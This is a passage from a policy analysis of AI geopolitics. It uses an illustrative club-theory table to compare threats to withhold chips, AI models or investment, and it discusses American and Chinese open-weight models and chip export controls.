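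American open models have the same effect. Kazakhstan built its two main Kazakh-language models on weights that Meta published. The AI Opportunity Statement supports both open and closed models.

The formula for Nordhaus's club shows why this matters more for some threats than others. The table uses illustrative numbers and assumes that a country would have to leave the rival organisation, at a cost of 4, to keep each benefit.

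| Withheld benefit | Value (b) | Share replaceable (r) | Loss, (1 − r)b | Does the country leave the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | 10 | 10% | 9 | Yes |
| AI models | 8 | 75% | 2 | No |
| Investment funds | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | No |

In this example, a threat to withhold models would work only if the country could replace less than half of their value. That might happen if the best closed models pulled far ahead of open ones, or if a government needed the strongest available model to defend against cyberattacks. Open models would still be useful for translation, teaching and most office work.

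The threat over chips is much harder to escape, because a country that downloads a Chinese model still needs chips to run it. Here r would have to rise to 60 per cent before the threat failed. Withholding chips may help to raise r, by giving Chinese manufacturers a protected market and foreign buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. Science and Technology Daily cites an Associated Press report that American controls have sped up the growth of China's chipmakers and weakened Nvidia there. The newspaper has an obvious interest in calling the controls a failure, but the controls do create the incentive it describes.

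China may not keep publishing its best models either. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told CEIAS that developers who give away their weights find it hard to charge much for their models, so Chinese companies might not earn enough to keep competing. Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading models. If it imposed them, countries would depend more on whichever power would still supply them, and belonging to China's organisation might become a way to get access. The weights already published would stay in circulation but become less useful as better models came out.
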